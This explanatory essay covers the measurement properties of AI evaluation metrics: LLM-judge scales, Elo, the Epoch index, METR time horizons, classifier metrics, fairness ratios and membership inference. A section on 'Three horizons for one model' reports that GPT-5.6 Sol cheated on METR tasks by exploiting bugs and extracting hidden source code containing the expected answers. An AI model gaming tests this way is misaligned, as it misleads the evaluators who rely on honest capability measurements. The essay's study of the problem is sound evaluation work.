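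If a judge had a stable internal score for each reply, moving from a 0–5 scale to a 0–100 scale would only multiply its ratings by 20. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested this with six language models in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*. They converted all ratings to a common range and measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which is 1 when ratings are identical and falls when they differ in order, level or spread. Agreement between the same model's ratings on different scales averaged 0.95 for toxicity and 0.74 for open-ended chatbot answers. Some of the disagreement may be run-to-run noise, because the judges ran at temperature 1.

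Twelve graduate students and the same six models also rated 150 items on each scale. Agreement between the average human and the average model was 0.853 on the 0–5 scale, 0.805 on 0–10 and 0.840 on 0–100. The paper recommends 0–5 on this basis, but the margins are small, and the 0–10 scale did best for chatbot answers. The more useful result is that pooling the items hid much lower agreement among the models on some tasks. On the 0–5 scale, their agreement with each other was 0.944 overall but 0.632 for chatbot answers and 0.573 for summaries, where humans reached 0.899 and 0.930.

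### An audit with known answers

Guerra, Qu and Hu (2026), in *The Judge is Part of the Experiment*, tested judges of truthfulness on answers known to be correct or wrong, much as a thermometer maker checks a scale at the freezing and boiling points of water. They took 1,500 questions from three benchmarks and had four small open-weight models rate one correct and one wrong answer to each question, from 1 to 5.

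| | Without the reference answer | With the reference answer |
|---|---|---|
| Mean rating of correct answers | 3.91 | 4.90 |
| Mean rating of wrong answers | 2.32 | 1.60 |
| Gap | 1.59 | 3.30 |
| Correct answers rated 4 or 5 | 73.3% | 97.5% |

Without the reference answer, the judges missed much of the difference between true and false answers. They also agreed little on the answers the experiment was meant to evaluate, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.235. Yet the latent-trait model that combined their ratings passed the usual convergence checks. Those checks test only whether the model's estimates have stabilized, so they can't detect that the judges don't know the answers.

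Guerra and colleagues used the known answers to fix the scale, setting correct ones at +1.5 and wrong ones at −1.5. These values are arbitrary, like 0 and 100 on the Celsius scale. A bigger concern is that the judges saw the reference answer only when they rated the known answers, so they were calibrated on an easier task than the one they were used for. The judges had only 7 to 9 billion parameters, and stronger ones may do better. For harmful requests, the equivalent audit would mix in replies that experts have already confirmed to be harmful or harmless.

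### Elo ratings and preference cycles

Testers can also show a judge two replies and ask which is better. The Bradley–Terry model turns such choices into a scale with the Rasch formula, except that a rival system takes the place of the request: the log-odds that A beats B are θ_A − θ_B. Elo ratings, which come from chess, use a different unit:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

A lead of 100 points means a 64% chance of winning and a lead of 400 points a 91% chance, whether the ratings are 1,300 and 1,200 or 300 and 200. Differences are therefore meaningful and ratios are not. (Chess organisations update ratings after each game, while the Bradley–Terry model fits all the comparisons at once.)

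These ratings contain no information about absolute safety. Katoch, Selby and colleagues (2026) note in *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* that a judge who compares two answers can't report that both are bad. If every chatbot in the pool became safer by the same number of logits, all the ratings would stay the same. A regulator who wanted to set a limit on an Elo rating would have to keep a fixed reference system in the pool.

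The scale also requires choices to be consistent. If A beats B 70% of the time and B beats C 70% of the time, each gap is 0.85 logits, so A should beat C 84% of the time. If A beat C only 70% of the time, the result would preserve the order but contradict the distances. If instead C beats A 70% of the time, the preferences form a cycle, and no set of ratings can represent them. The Bradley–Terry model would give all three systems the same rating and predict 50% for every pair, although one system wins 70% of the time in each. Cycles can arise when a judge applies different criteria to different pairs, for example by judging one pair on politeness and another on accuracy.

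Li and colleagues cite earlier studies in which language models produced such cycles. In one of these, by Feng and colleagues, leading judges' preferences were inconsistent in about a quarter of difficult cases, though not every inconsistency is a cycle.

Katoch and colleagues extended the model with terms for a judge's biases and fitted it to MT-Bench, a set of chatbot answers that GPT-4 had compared and scored. The judge favoured longer answers, and chatbots from its own developer had about 1.5 times the odds of winning that their estimated ability implied. The corrected and uncorrected rankings had a Kendall correlation of 0.80, so they disagreed on about one pair of chatbots in ten. But the correction raised the estimates for chatbots from the judge's own developer, whereas removing favouritism should lower them. The choice of statistical model therefore affects the ranking, but these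 results don't establish that the corrected ranking is better.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The research organisation Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into one capability score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Its statistical model gives each AI model a capability and each benchmark a difficulty and a slope, so some benchmarks carry more weight than others. Epoch then rescales the fitted capabilities linearly so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150.

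The ratio between two models' Epoch scores depends on the values Epoch assigned to its two anchor models, so it doesn't measure how many times more capable one model is than the other. Epoch has put GPT-4 at 125.8 and GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, at 167, about a third higher. If Epoch had assigned 30 and 50 to the anchors, the scores would be 25.8 and 67, and Astra's would be 2.6 times GPT-4's. Epoch says that absolute values are meaningless on their own.

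Differences don't have this problem. Epoch describes the scale as linear, so in theory a gain from 100 to 110 is as impressive as one from 140 to 150. It adds that other quantities may not rise linearly with the index. When the index launched, 5 points corresponded roughly to a doubling of the length of task a model could complete. At that rate, the 41.2 points between GPT-4 and Astra represent about eight doublings, or a 300-fold increase in task length.

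Rates of progress can also be compared, since the ratio of two slopes doesn't depend on the scale's origin or unit. In November 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reported on progress at Anthropic. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), an index of benchmark results that Anthropic uses had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. An earlier estimate of 1.7 had left out unreleased models. METR warned that the index covers tasks whose results are easy to check and may exaggerate the real improvement.

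Such a statement needs a true interval scale, because if each point at the top of the index represented less capability than a point lower down, steady progress would look like acceleration. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, an essay that raises doubts like Michell's, argues that modelling assumptions determine the intervals of the index, as they do for IQ. It adds that people design benchmarks around the models of the day, so the acceleration since 2024 in both the index and METR's task lengths could partly be a shared artefact. The 1.9 is therefore a sound description of the index but a more doubtful one of capability.

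Setting a limit on such an index is harder than using it to compare systems. Epoch AI refits the whole statistical model when new results arrive, so a system's score can shift slightly even if that system hasn't been retested. A rule that set a limit of 160 points would therefore have to specify an edition of the index. The two anchor models have no uncertainty by construction, and Epoch AI explains that every other model's interval describes its position relative to them.

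### METR's time horizon

METR expresses the difficulty of a task in human working time, which has a natural unit. Skilled professionals attempt most of the tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR takes the geometric mean of their successful times. It then fits a logistic curve to each AI agent's results. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% time horizon as the task length at which this curve predicts success half the time. With t for the human time, h for the horizon and b for the steepness of the curve,

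odds of success = (h/t)^b

This is close to the Rasch formula, with the logarithm of human time as the difficulty. Because the difficulties are based on measured times, h is a length of time with a true zero, so doubling times are well defined.

Time horizons are well defined for task length on a particular set of tasks. METR (2026) reported that when it enlarged its task suite in January 2026, the horizons of two GPT-4 versions fell by 35% and 57%, and GPT-5's rose by 55%. The doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 to 131 days, although the models had not changed.

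The ratio between two models' time horizons also depends on the required reliability. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists values from METR's data file as of October 2026. At 50% reliability, Claude Opus 4.6 has a horizon of about 12.0 hours and GPT-5.2 has one of about 5.9 hours, a ratio of about 2. The intervals are wide, with Claude Opus 4.6's running from 5.3 to 60.6 hours. At 80% reliability, the horizons are almost equal, at 70 and 66 minutes. Both ratios are valid comparisons of task length, but neither is the ratio of the two models' capabilities.

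A doubled horizon does not mean doubled risk either. Suppose a cyberattack would take a skilled person 20 hours and b is 1. As the horizon goes from 1 hour to 2, the chance that an agent completes the attack rises from 5% to 9%. As it goes from 16 hours to 32, the chance rises from 44% to 62%. The second doubling adds about four times as many percentage points as the first.

METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), appeared in November. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that it adds much longer tasks and some that require judgement. METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. Time horizons kept growing on tasks with checkable answers. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information,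 puts the horizon of recent models such as GPT-6 Astra at about a working week and the doubling time at 3.6 months.

Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses internal data from OpenAI and Google to argue that such time horizons greatly overstate the length of real research tasks that AI can do, and that the gap is growing. METR says its tasks are cleaner than most paid work. If the gap is growing, no constant factor converts benchmark hours into hours of real work, and the time horizon for real work takes longer to double than the benchmark horizon.

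### Three horizons for one model

In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any public model it had evaluated with the same agent software. Cheating meant exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task disallowed. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The model's estimated time horizon depends on how METR treats the cheating attempts.

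| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest, or about four and a half doublings, which equals a year and a half of progress at one doubling every four months. The treatment of cheating attempts matters so much partly because the suite had few long tasks. The Decoder reports that only five of the suite's 228 tasks were meant to take 16 hours or more, and discarding the cheating attempts left several informative long tasks with no data. METR considered none of the three figures robust and relied on other benchmark results and the long-term trend to conclude that the model was not far beyond the state of the art.

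More long tasks would narrow the intervals, but the three treatments of cheating would still measure different things. Counting cheating as failure measures how long a task the model can complete by the rules, while counting it as success measures how long a task it can get the scoring software to accept. Discarding the cheating attempts leaves only the tasks on which the model didn't cheat, which may be unusually easy or well protected against cheating.

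METR's standard treatment suits a measure of honest work, but it can mislead anyone who reads a long horizon as a sign of danger. If a model starts to cheat on tasks it could have solved honestly, its horizon falls and it looks less dangerous, even though it has become less trustworthy and is no less capable.

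## Accuracy, F-measure, AUC and calibration error

AI safety testers use classifiers as judges to label a chatbot's replies, and companies use them as filters to block dangerous requests. People usually evaluate these classifiers with standard metrics for predictive models. All of these metrics are deterministic as scoring rules (calibration error only once its bins are fixed), but they differ in validity, monotonicity and scale type.

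In *Selecting a classification performance measure*, David Hand, Peter Christen and Sumayya Ziyad distinguish a metric's structural properties from its fit to the problem. Structural properties, such as monotonicity or a range from 0 to 1, follow from the formula. Fit depends on what matters to the user, such as whether a missed threat is worse than a false alarm. They argue that fit is crucial, but that most of the literature treats structural properties as equally important. When they ranked four classifiers with ten metrics on two datasets, a classifier's rank could change radically depending on the metric.

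Accuracy, the share of items that a classifier labels correctly, is monotonic but is often a poor risk metric because it treats a miss and a false alarm as equally serious. Weighting the two errors differently is a simple fix. Accuracy is still the usual choice. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to review 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences. At the two conferences outside health care, more than half of the papers that evaluated binary classifiers used accuracy.

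### F1 and the share of harmful items

The F-measure combines precision, the share of flagged items that are harmful, with recall, the share of harmful items that the classifier flags. Its usual form, F1, is the harmonic mean of the two. In terms of true positives (TP), false positives (FP) and false negatives (FN), this is

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

Suppose a filter catches 90% of harmful requests and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones.

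| | Half of requests harmful | 1% of requests harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Requests | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Harmful and flagged (TP) | 450 | 90 |
| Harmful and missed (FN) | 50 | 10 |
| Harmless but flagged (FP) | 25 | 495 |
| Precision | 95% | 15% |
| F1 | 0.92 | 0.26 |

The score changed although the filter did not, because F1 depends on the mix of requests as well as on the filter. The fall in precision matters to anyone who has to review the flagged requests, since 85% of them are now false alarms. But it also makes F1 scores from different tests hard to compare. A second filter that catches only 60% of harmful requests and flags 10% of harmless ones is worse than the first on both counts, yet it would score 0.71 on the balanced test, far above the first filter's 0.26 on the realistic one.

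To make scores comparable, developers can publish the share of harmful items caught (t) and the share of harmless items flagged (f). Anyone can then calculate F1 for a stated prevalence r, the share of items that are harmful:

F1 = 2rt / (r + rt + (1 − r)f)

This assumes that t and f stay the same in use, which may be optimistic if real harmful requests are harder to recognise than the ones in the test. By the same formula, a program that flags everything scores 2r/(1 + r), which is 0.67 when half of the items are harmful and 0.02 when 1% are. This is how a program that always answers "unsafe" could score 0.690 on R-Judge.

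True negatives don't appear in F1. This suits search engines, where a huge number of correctly ignored documents shouldn't inflate the score, but Hand and his co-authors note that people often use F1 in applications far removed from search. They also point out that F1 is not the probability of any event, although precision and recall are. They describe a close relative that is easier to interpret:

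F* = TP / (TP + FP + FN) = F1 / (2 − F1)

F* is the share of items that are both harmful and flagged, among all items that are harmful, flagged or both. F1 and F* always rank two classifiers the same way on one test, but their averages over several tests can rank them differently. If one judge has F1 scores of 0.90 and 0.50 on two tests and another has 0.71 on both, the second has the higher average F1 (0.71 against 0.70), but the first has the higher average F* (0.58 against 0.55). Unless there is a reason to prefer the spacing of F1, it is safer to treat F1 as an ordinal scale.

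### AUC

Most classifiers give each item a score and flag the items above a threshold. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but increases misses. The ROC curve plots the true positive rate t against the false positive rate f at every threshold, and AUC is the area under this curve. It equals the probability that a random harmful item gets a higher score than a random harmless one, with ties counting as half. AUC is 1 for perfect separation and 0.5 for random scores.

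AUC requires no threshold and doesn't depend on prevalence, so it avoids the main problem with F1. But it uses only the order of the scores. If a developer divided all of a filter's scores by 100, a request with a 90% probability of being harmful would get a score of 0.9%, and AUC would stay the same. AUC therefore doesn't measure calibration, which is how closely predicted probabilities match actual frequencies.

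A higher AUC doesn't always mean fewer or less serious errors. Suppose filters X and Y each score every request either high or low and flag the high ones.

| | Filter X | Filter Y |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests flagged | 60% | 95% |
| Harmless requests flagged | 1% | 30% |
| AUC | 0.795 | 0.825 |
| Misses in 10,000 requests, 100 of them harmful | 40 | 5 |
| False alarms in the same requests | 99 | 2,970 |

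If a miss counts as 20 false alarms, X's errors total 899 false alarms and Y's total 3,070. Y is better only if a miss counts as more than 82 false alarms. The AUC ranking can be wrong because the ROC curves cross, with X's higher on the left and Y's higher on the right. Crossing is common. In a 1998 comparison by Provost and colleagues, only one of ten datasets had a classifier whose curve was never below the others.

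### Hand's critique and the replies

Hand (2009), in *Measuring classifier performance*, raised a deeper objection. If a user knows how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm, there is a best threshold and a lowest possible loss. A user who doesn't know this cost ratio can average the lowest loss over many ratios, giving each a weight. Hand proved that AUC amounts to such an average (for a curve without dents):

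average lowest loss = 2r(1 − r)(1 − AUC)

AUC's weights depend on the classifier's own scores. On a test with equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests, filter X's AUC puts 70% of the weight on a miss being as bad as about 2.5 false alarms, and 30% on a miss being as bad as a sixtieth of a false alarm. Filter Y's AUC puts about 63% of the weight on a miss being as bad as 0.3 false alarms, and the rest on a miss being as bad as 14. But the severity of missing a weapons request doesn't depend on which filter a company buys. Hand says that comparing classifiers by AUC is like measuring one person's height in inches and another's in centimetres, then comparing the numbers.

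He proposed the H measure, which uses the same weights for every classifier. By default, the weights are highest where the two types of error are equally serious and fall to zero where only one of them matters. In an example with bank customers, one classifier had the higher AUC (0.591 against 0.567) and the other had the higher H (0.038 against 0.035). Both classifiers were poor and the differences were small, so the example shows that the two measures can rank classifiers differently, but it doesn't show that they often do.

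Flach, Hernández-Orallo and Ferri (2011) replied in *A Coherent Interpretation of AUC as a Measure of Aggregated Classification Performance* that the problem comes from Hand's assumption that users always choose the best threshold. They instead use a random item's score as the threshold, whatever the costs are. If all cost ratios are equally likely and the classes are the same size, the expected loss is then (1 − AUC)/2 + 1/4. The weights no longer depend on the classifier. Even a perfect ranking has an expected loss of 1/4, because many of the random thresholds are bad. Flach and colleagues add that AUC was always coherent as a measure of ranking, which Hand's argument doesn't dispute.

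In *When is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve an appropriate measure...*, Hand and Anagnostopoulos (2013) accepted that this reading of AUC is coherent but found it unrealistic. A random item's score, used as a threshold, is as likely to flag almost everything as almost nothing, and few people who run a filter are that undecided about how much to flag. The objection seems fair and leaves AUC with a narrower use. Flores and colleagues recommend it for decisions with a quota that isn't known in advance, as when human reviewers can check only a certain number of flagged requests a day.

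A weakness of the H measure is that someone has to choose its weights. *Visualization of Tradeoff in Evaluation* (2015) calls the assumptions behind them arbitrary, and Hand and Anagnostopoulos had proposed a different default for classes of unequal size in *A better Beta for the H measure of classification performance* (2012). H values are therefore comparable only if they use the same weights. H values also depend on prevalence. Hernández-Orallo, Flach and Ferri (2012) recommend a more general procedure of working out how users will set the threshold, given what they will know, and then comparing expected losses. For a filter that may block at most 1% of harmless requests, a tester can report the share of harmful requests it catches at that limit.

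### Log loss and the Brier score

Some classifiers output a probability p that an item is harmful. Let y be 1 if the item is harmful and 0 if it isn't. The Brier score is the average of (y − p)² over all items. Log loss is the average over all items of −ln p if the item is harmful and −ln(1 − p) if it isn't. Lower values are better for both.

Both are proper scoring rules, which means that an honest forecast has the best expected score. If an item is harmful with probability q, the expected Brier score of a forecast p is

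q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

and this is lowest when p equals q. Some natural alternatives lack this property. If the metric were the absolute error |y − p| and q were 0.3, an honest forecast of 0.3 would have an expected error of 0.42, while a forecast of 0 would have an expected error of only 0.30. Developers who trained a filter on that metric would push its forecasts towards 0 and 1.

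The Brier score and log loss are optimized by the same forecast, but they differ in how much they penalize other forecasts. Suppose a request is harmful. Raising the forecast probability of harm from 0.1% to 1% improves the Brier score by 0.018, and raising it from 50% to 60% improves the score by 0.090, five times as much. The same two changes improve log loss by 2.30 and 0.18, so the second improvement is about a thirteenth of the first.

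The Brier score and log loss can rank two judges differently. Suppose judge P rates 100 harmful replies, giving 99 of them a 90% probability of being harmful and the last one 0.01%, while judge Q gives all of them 85%. P has the better Brier score (0.0199 against 0.0225), but Q has the better log loss (0.16 against 0.20).

Flores and colleagues explain the disagreement by how the scores weight different error costs. If a false alarm costs c and a miss costs 1 − c, the best threshold is c. A classifier that assigns a harmful item a probability p of being harmful therefore misses it whenever c is above p. If all values of c from 0 to 1 count equally, the average cost is (1 − p)²/2, which is half of the item's Brier score. (Their formula omits the factor of 2.) If each value of c instead has the weight 1/(c(1 − c)), the total is −ln p, the item's log loss. When a miss is 99 times as bad as a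 false alarm, c is 0.01, and log loss gives this case about 25 times as much weight as the case where both errors cost the same.

Log loss gives extra weight to cases where a miss is far worse than a false alarm, which seems to suit dangers such as weapons recipes, but it gives the same extra weight to the opposite extreme, where a false alarm is 99 times as bad as a miss. Medical statisticians have similarly criticised the Brier score for including assumptions about the relative harm of the two errors that no doctor would accept. Flores and colleagues therefore propose versions of both rules that average only over a plausible range of c.

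Neither the Brier score nor log loss can be compared across tests with different prevalence. A filter that gives every request a probability equal to the prevalence has a Brier score of 0.25 if half of the requests are harmful and 0.0099 if 1% are, though in both cases it cannot distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. Reports should therefore include the score of this constant forecast on the same requests. A single extreme error can also dominate log loss, which becomes infinite if a harmful request is given a probability of exactly 0.

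### Expected calibration error

A filter is calibrated if 80% of the requests to which it gives a probability of 80% are harmful, and likewise for every other probability. Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between forecasts and frequencies. Since a filter may never give exactly the same probability twice, testers usually sort the n items into bins of similar forecasts and calculate

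ECE = Σ (n_b / n) × |h_b − p_b|

where n_b is the number of items in bin b, h_b is the share of them that are harmful and p_b is their average forecast. For a language model that answers questions, testers compare its confidence with its accuracy in the same way.

ECE depends on how the forecasts are binned. Suppose a filter gives 100 requests a 55% probability of being harmful, and 65 of them are. It gives another 100 a probability of 65%, and 55 of them are harmful. With a separate bin for each group, the forecast differs from the share of harmful requests by 0.10 in both bins, so ECE is 0.10. With one bin for all 200, the average forecast and the share of harmful requests are both 60%, so ECE is zero. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) warns that binning can hide opposite errors in this way.

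Narrow bins contain fewer items, which creates a bias in the other direction. If a perfectly calibrated filter gives ten requests a probability of 50%, the share that turns out to be harmful will differ from 50% by about 12 points on average, by chance. With 1,000 requests, the average difference is about 1.3 points. Because ECE adds up absolute gaps, these chance errors can't cancel between bins. A calibrated filter will therefore look miscalibrated on a small test, and a developer can improve the filter's score by using fewer bins. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) proves that, for a version of ECE with squared gaps, binning never raises the true value, but the estimate from a sample is biased, and the bias disappears only if the number of bins grows more slowly than the sample.

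Some researchers choose the number of bins from the data. *Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty* (2026) uses the largest number of bins for which accuracy still rises from each bin to the next. This is reasonable if higher confidence goes with higher accuracy. In the example with 200 requests it doesn't, and with equally filled bins the rule would put all the requests in one bin and give an ECE of zero.

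A bigger problem for a risk metric is that a useless forecast can get a perfect score. If 1% of requests are harmful and a filter gives every request a 1% probability of being harmful, its ECE is zero. The filter from the F1 example, by comparison, could give a probability of 25% to the requests it flags and 0.1% to the rest.

| | Always 1% | Catches 90%, flags 5% of harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
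| ECE | 0 | 0.006 |
| Brier score | 0.0099 | 0.0092 |
| AUC | 0.5 | 0.925 |

Only 15% of the flagged requests are harmful, so the useful filter overestimates their risk and has the worse ECE, though it does better on the other two metrics. ECE correctly measures calibration, but calibration alone is a poor measure of how well a filter protects people.

ECE is not a proper scoring rule either. According to *Truthful Calibration Measures for Sequential Prediction* (2026), a forecaster who reports the true probabilities gets an error above zero because of chance, while one who strategically misreports them can get exactly zero.

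### Repairs to calibration error

Tiny changes in forecasts can also cause large changes in ECE. Suppose half of all requests are harmful and a filter gives every request a 0.5 probability of being harmful, so ECE is zero. If the filter instead gives 0.499 to every harmful request and 0.501 to every harmless one, ECE computed without bins rises to 0.501, even though each forecast changed by only 0.001.

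Błasiok, Gopalan, Hu and Nakkiran introduced a measure without such jumps in *A Unifying Theory of Distance from Calibration* (2022). The distance from calibration is the smallest average change to a filter's forecasts that would make them perfectly calibrated. In the example it is at most 0.001, because moving all the forecasts back to 0.5 would calibrate them perfectly.

Smooth calibration error, which dates from 2008, is easier to work with. It is the largest value that the average of w(p)(y − p) can reach, where w is a weight between −1 and 1 that changes by no more than the forecast does. If w could change freely, it could be 1 at 0.499 and −1 at 0.501, and the result would be ECE. Because those forecasts are only 0.002 apart, their weights can differ by at most 0.002, and the smooth error is about 0.0005. *$L_2$-Regularized Empirical Risk Minimization Guarantees Small Smooth Calibration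 Error* (2025) gives the relation between the two measures:

smooth error ≤ distance from calibration ≤ 4√(2 × smooth error)

The upper bound is loose. A smooth error of 0.0005 guarantees only that the distance is below about 0.13.

Testers can't always measure the distance itself. *Computational and Statistical Hardness of Calibration Distance* (2026) notes that forecasts and outcomes alone don't determine it, however many a tester collects. A variant called the lower distance is more tractable, and *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (2025) explains that smooth error matches it to within a constant factor. That paper also proposes a calibration measure that doesn't reward misreporting. But *Truthful Calibration Measures* proves that when forecasts and outcomes arrive one after another, no measure can be exactly truthful and also reliably separate calibrated forecasters from miscalibrated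 ones, so approximate truthfulness is the best available option there.

*V-ECE* (2026) keeps ordinary calibration error but estimates it without bins, by fitting a function that corrects the forecasts. The estimate is right as long as the function correctly identifies whether each forecast is too high or too low. A constant forecast at the base rate still gets a perfect score under all of these repairs, because it is calibrated. Testers who report calibration error therefore also need to report AUC or a proper scoring rule.

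| Metric | Does a better classifier score better? | Scale type | Comparable across | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Yes, if both errors are equally bad | Ratio, for the share of errors | Tests with the same prevalence | Rewards never flagging anything when harm is rare |
| F1 | Yes, on one set of items | Ordinal | Tests with the same prevalence | Changes with the mix of items |
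| AUC | Yes, at putting items in order | Ratio, for the share of pairs in the wrong order | Tests with different prevalence but similar items | Ignores calibration and hides crossing curves |
| Log loss | Yes, on average, if its cost weights fit | Ratio, for loss under those weights | Classifiers tested on the same items | One confident error can dominate |
| Brier score | Yes, on average, if its cost weights fit | Ratio, for loss under those weights | Classifiers tested on the same items | Looks excellent whenever harm is rare |
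| ECE | No, except at calibration | Ratio, for the average gap with given bins | Tests of the same size with the same bins | Gives a constant forecast a perfect score |

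## Fairness, privacy, robustness and explanation metrics

Besides performance, Piorkowski and colleagues named four dimensions of risk: fairness, privacy, robustness against attack, and explainability.

### Two ways to compare selection rates

When a model screens job applicants, a group's selection rate is the share of its applicants that the model selects. *Bias Mitigation for Machine Learning Classifiers* (2022) gives the two usual ways to compare the rates of two groups. One metric subtracts the rates (statistical parity difference) and the other divides them (disparate impact). If p₁ is the rate of the group that does better and p₂ the rate of the other group, then

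difference = p₁ − p₂

ratio = p₂ / p₁

Each metric has a customary limit. *Ensuring Fairness with Transparent Auditing of Quantitative Bias in AI Systems* (2024) describes the 80% rule of the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, under which a minority's selection rate must be at least 80% of the majority's. Researchers commonly accept a difference below 0.1 (10 percentage points), though *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) notes that this convention is not legally binding.

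| | Job 1 | Job 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Selection rates | 2% and 1% | 60% and 50% |
| Difference | 1 point | 10 points |
| Ratio | 0.50 | 0.83 |
| Difference below 0.1? | Yes | No |
| Ratio at least 0.8? | No | Yes |

The difference is larger at job 2, but the ratio is lower at job 1, so each job passes one limit and fails the other. If 1,000 people from each group apply, the second group gets 10 fewer places than the first at job 1 and 100 fewer at job 2. But an applicant from the second group is half as likely to get a place as one from the first group at job 1, and 83% as likely at job 2. The difference is a valid measure of how many people the gap affects, and the ratio is a valid measure of how much it changes one person's chances.

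This ratio depends on which outcome the tester counts, as does the ratio of two chatbots' failure rates. At job 1, one group's acceptance rate is twice the other's, but their rejection rates (98% and 99%) are almost equal. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* points out that a low ratio is bad for a minority if the model predicts who will pass the bar exam, but a high ratio is bad if it predicts who will default on a loan. *Bias Mitigation for Machine Learning Classifiers* cites advice to avoid ratios because they are harder to interpret.

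Neither metric depends on whether the selected applicants were suitable. A third metric, equalized odds difference, compares the groups' true and false positive rates, so it can detect unequal error rates even when selection rates are equal.

### False alarms in small groups

Both metrics are deterministic for a fixed set of applicants, but they can vary a lot from one set to the next if a group is small. The table below assumes a minority of 50 applicants, a very large majority, and a model that is equally likely to select people from either group.

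| True selection rate of both groups | Chance that the ratio is below 0.8 | Chance that the minority's rate is at least 10 points lower |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 25% | 0.5% |
| 50% | 6% | 10% |

An auditor who applies the 80% rule to a selective employer would therefore wrongly flag a fair model 25% of the time. With 500 minority applicants, that rate falls to between 5% and 6%. *Beyond Internal Data* (2025) also warns that small shifts in the underlying probabilities can change the ratio a lot, and the researchers excluded scenarios in which the ratio exceeded 5.

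A confidence interval would show how much of a gap could be due to chance. Piorkowski and colleagues mention a New York City law that requires independent auditors to assess hiring models for disparate impact but sets no compliance threshold. Omitting a threshold avoids automatic false alarms but leaves readers to decide which gaps matter.

### Levelling down

A developer can close a gap between groups by treating one group worse. Suppose a screening model detects 90% of cancers in one group of patients and 80% in another. If the developer degrades the model until it detects 80% in both, the difference falls to 0 and the ratio rises to 1. The model now misses 10 more of every 100 cancers in the first group, and nobody in the second group benefits. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) calls this levelling down and attributes it to methods that enforce equality between groups while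 preserving as much accuracy as possible.

Whether this violates monotonicity depends on the construct. If fairness means only equality, the degraded model is fairer and its score should improve. But if a model is better whenever it improves results for some group and worsens them for none, the original model is better yet gets the worse score, which violates monotonicity. A risk metric should reflect harm, so the second reading seems more appropriate for cancer screening.

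Testers can detect levelling down by publishing each group's rate alongside the gap, and by counting a smaller gap as progress only if the worse-off group's rate has improved. Levelling down is less serious when the number of people selected is fixed, as for most jobs, because a place that one applicant loses goes to another.

### Membership inference

A trained model can reveal information about the people in its training data. In a membership-inference attack, the attacker tries to work out whether a particular record was in that data. If a hospital trained the model on records of patients with HIV, correctly guessing that a person's record was included reveals their diagnosis.

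The simplest score for such an attack is its accuracy on equal numbers of members and non-members. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) shows that two attacks with the same accuracy can pose very different privacy risks. One attack is always right about a known 0.1% of users and guesses at random about the rest. Another is right 50.05% of the time about every user. Both have an accuracy of 50.05%, but the second is practically useless, while the first exposes 1,000 people in a million with certainty.

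"Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles" recommends reporting the true-positive rate at a low false-positive rate. This is the share of members (records in the training data) that an attack identifies when it wrongly flags, for example, only 0.1% of non-members. One simple attack guesses that a record is a member if the model's error on it is small. Against an image classifier, it was right 60% of the time but identified no members at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, because the images it was most confident about were no more likely to be members than the others.

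LiRA, a stronger attack by the same researchers, trains many "shadow" models, some with the record in question and some without it. It then checks which group the target model's confidence about that record matches more closely. In *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions*, Jebreel and Sánchez (2026) compared a version of LiRA that needs less compute with a simple threshold attack on an image classifier. The threshold attack had the higher AUC (60% against 56%). But at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, it identified only 0.1% of members, no better than chance, while LiRA identified 3.3%.

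Even this metric depends on both the model and the attack. A low rate means that one attack identified few members, and a better attack might identify more. The rate can also fall without any loss of accuracy. When Jebreel and Sánchez used standard techniques against overfitting (learning the training data too closely), the full version of LiRA identified 2.7% of members instead of 10.3%. Starting from a model pretrained on other images reduced this to 0.5%, and the classifier's test accuracy rose from 93.6% to 97.0%.

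### Who is exposed, and how surely

An audit that measures total exposure well may still be unreliable at identifying which people are exposed. Jebreel and Sánchez repeated the whole procedure 12 times with different random seeds, at a strict false-positive rate of 0.001%. On average, only about half of the records that LiRA flagged in either of two runs were flagged in both. Across all 12 runs, it flagged 4,833 records at least once but only 367 every time.

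Each run trained new models, so this variation shows that a record's exposure depends partly on chance events in training, not that the metric gives an unchanged system different scores. The ranking of all records by vulnerability was more stable, with an average rank correlation of 0.83 between runs. A developer who wants to protect the most exposed people should therefore extend protection well down the ranking, beyond the records flagged in one run.

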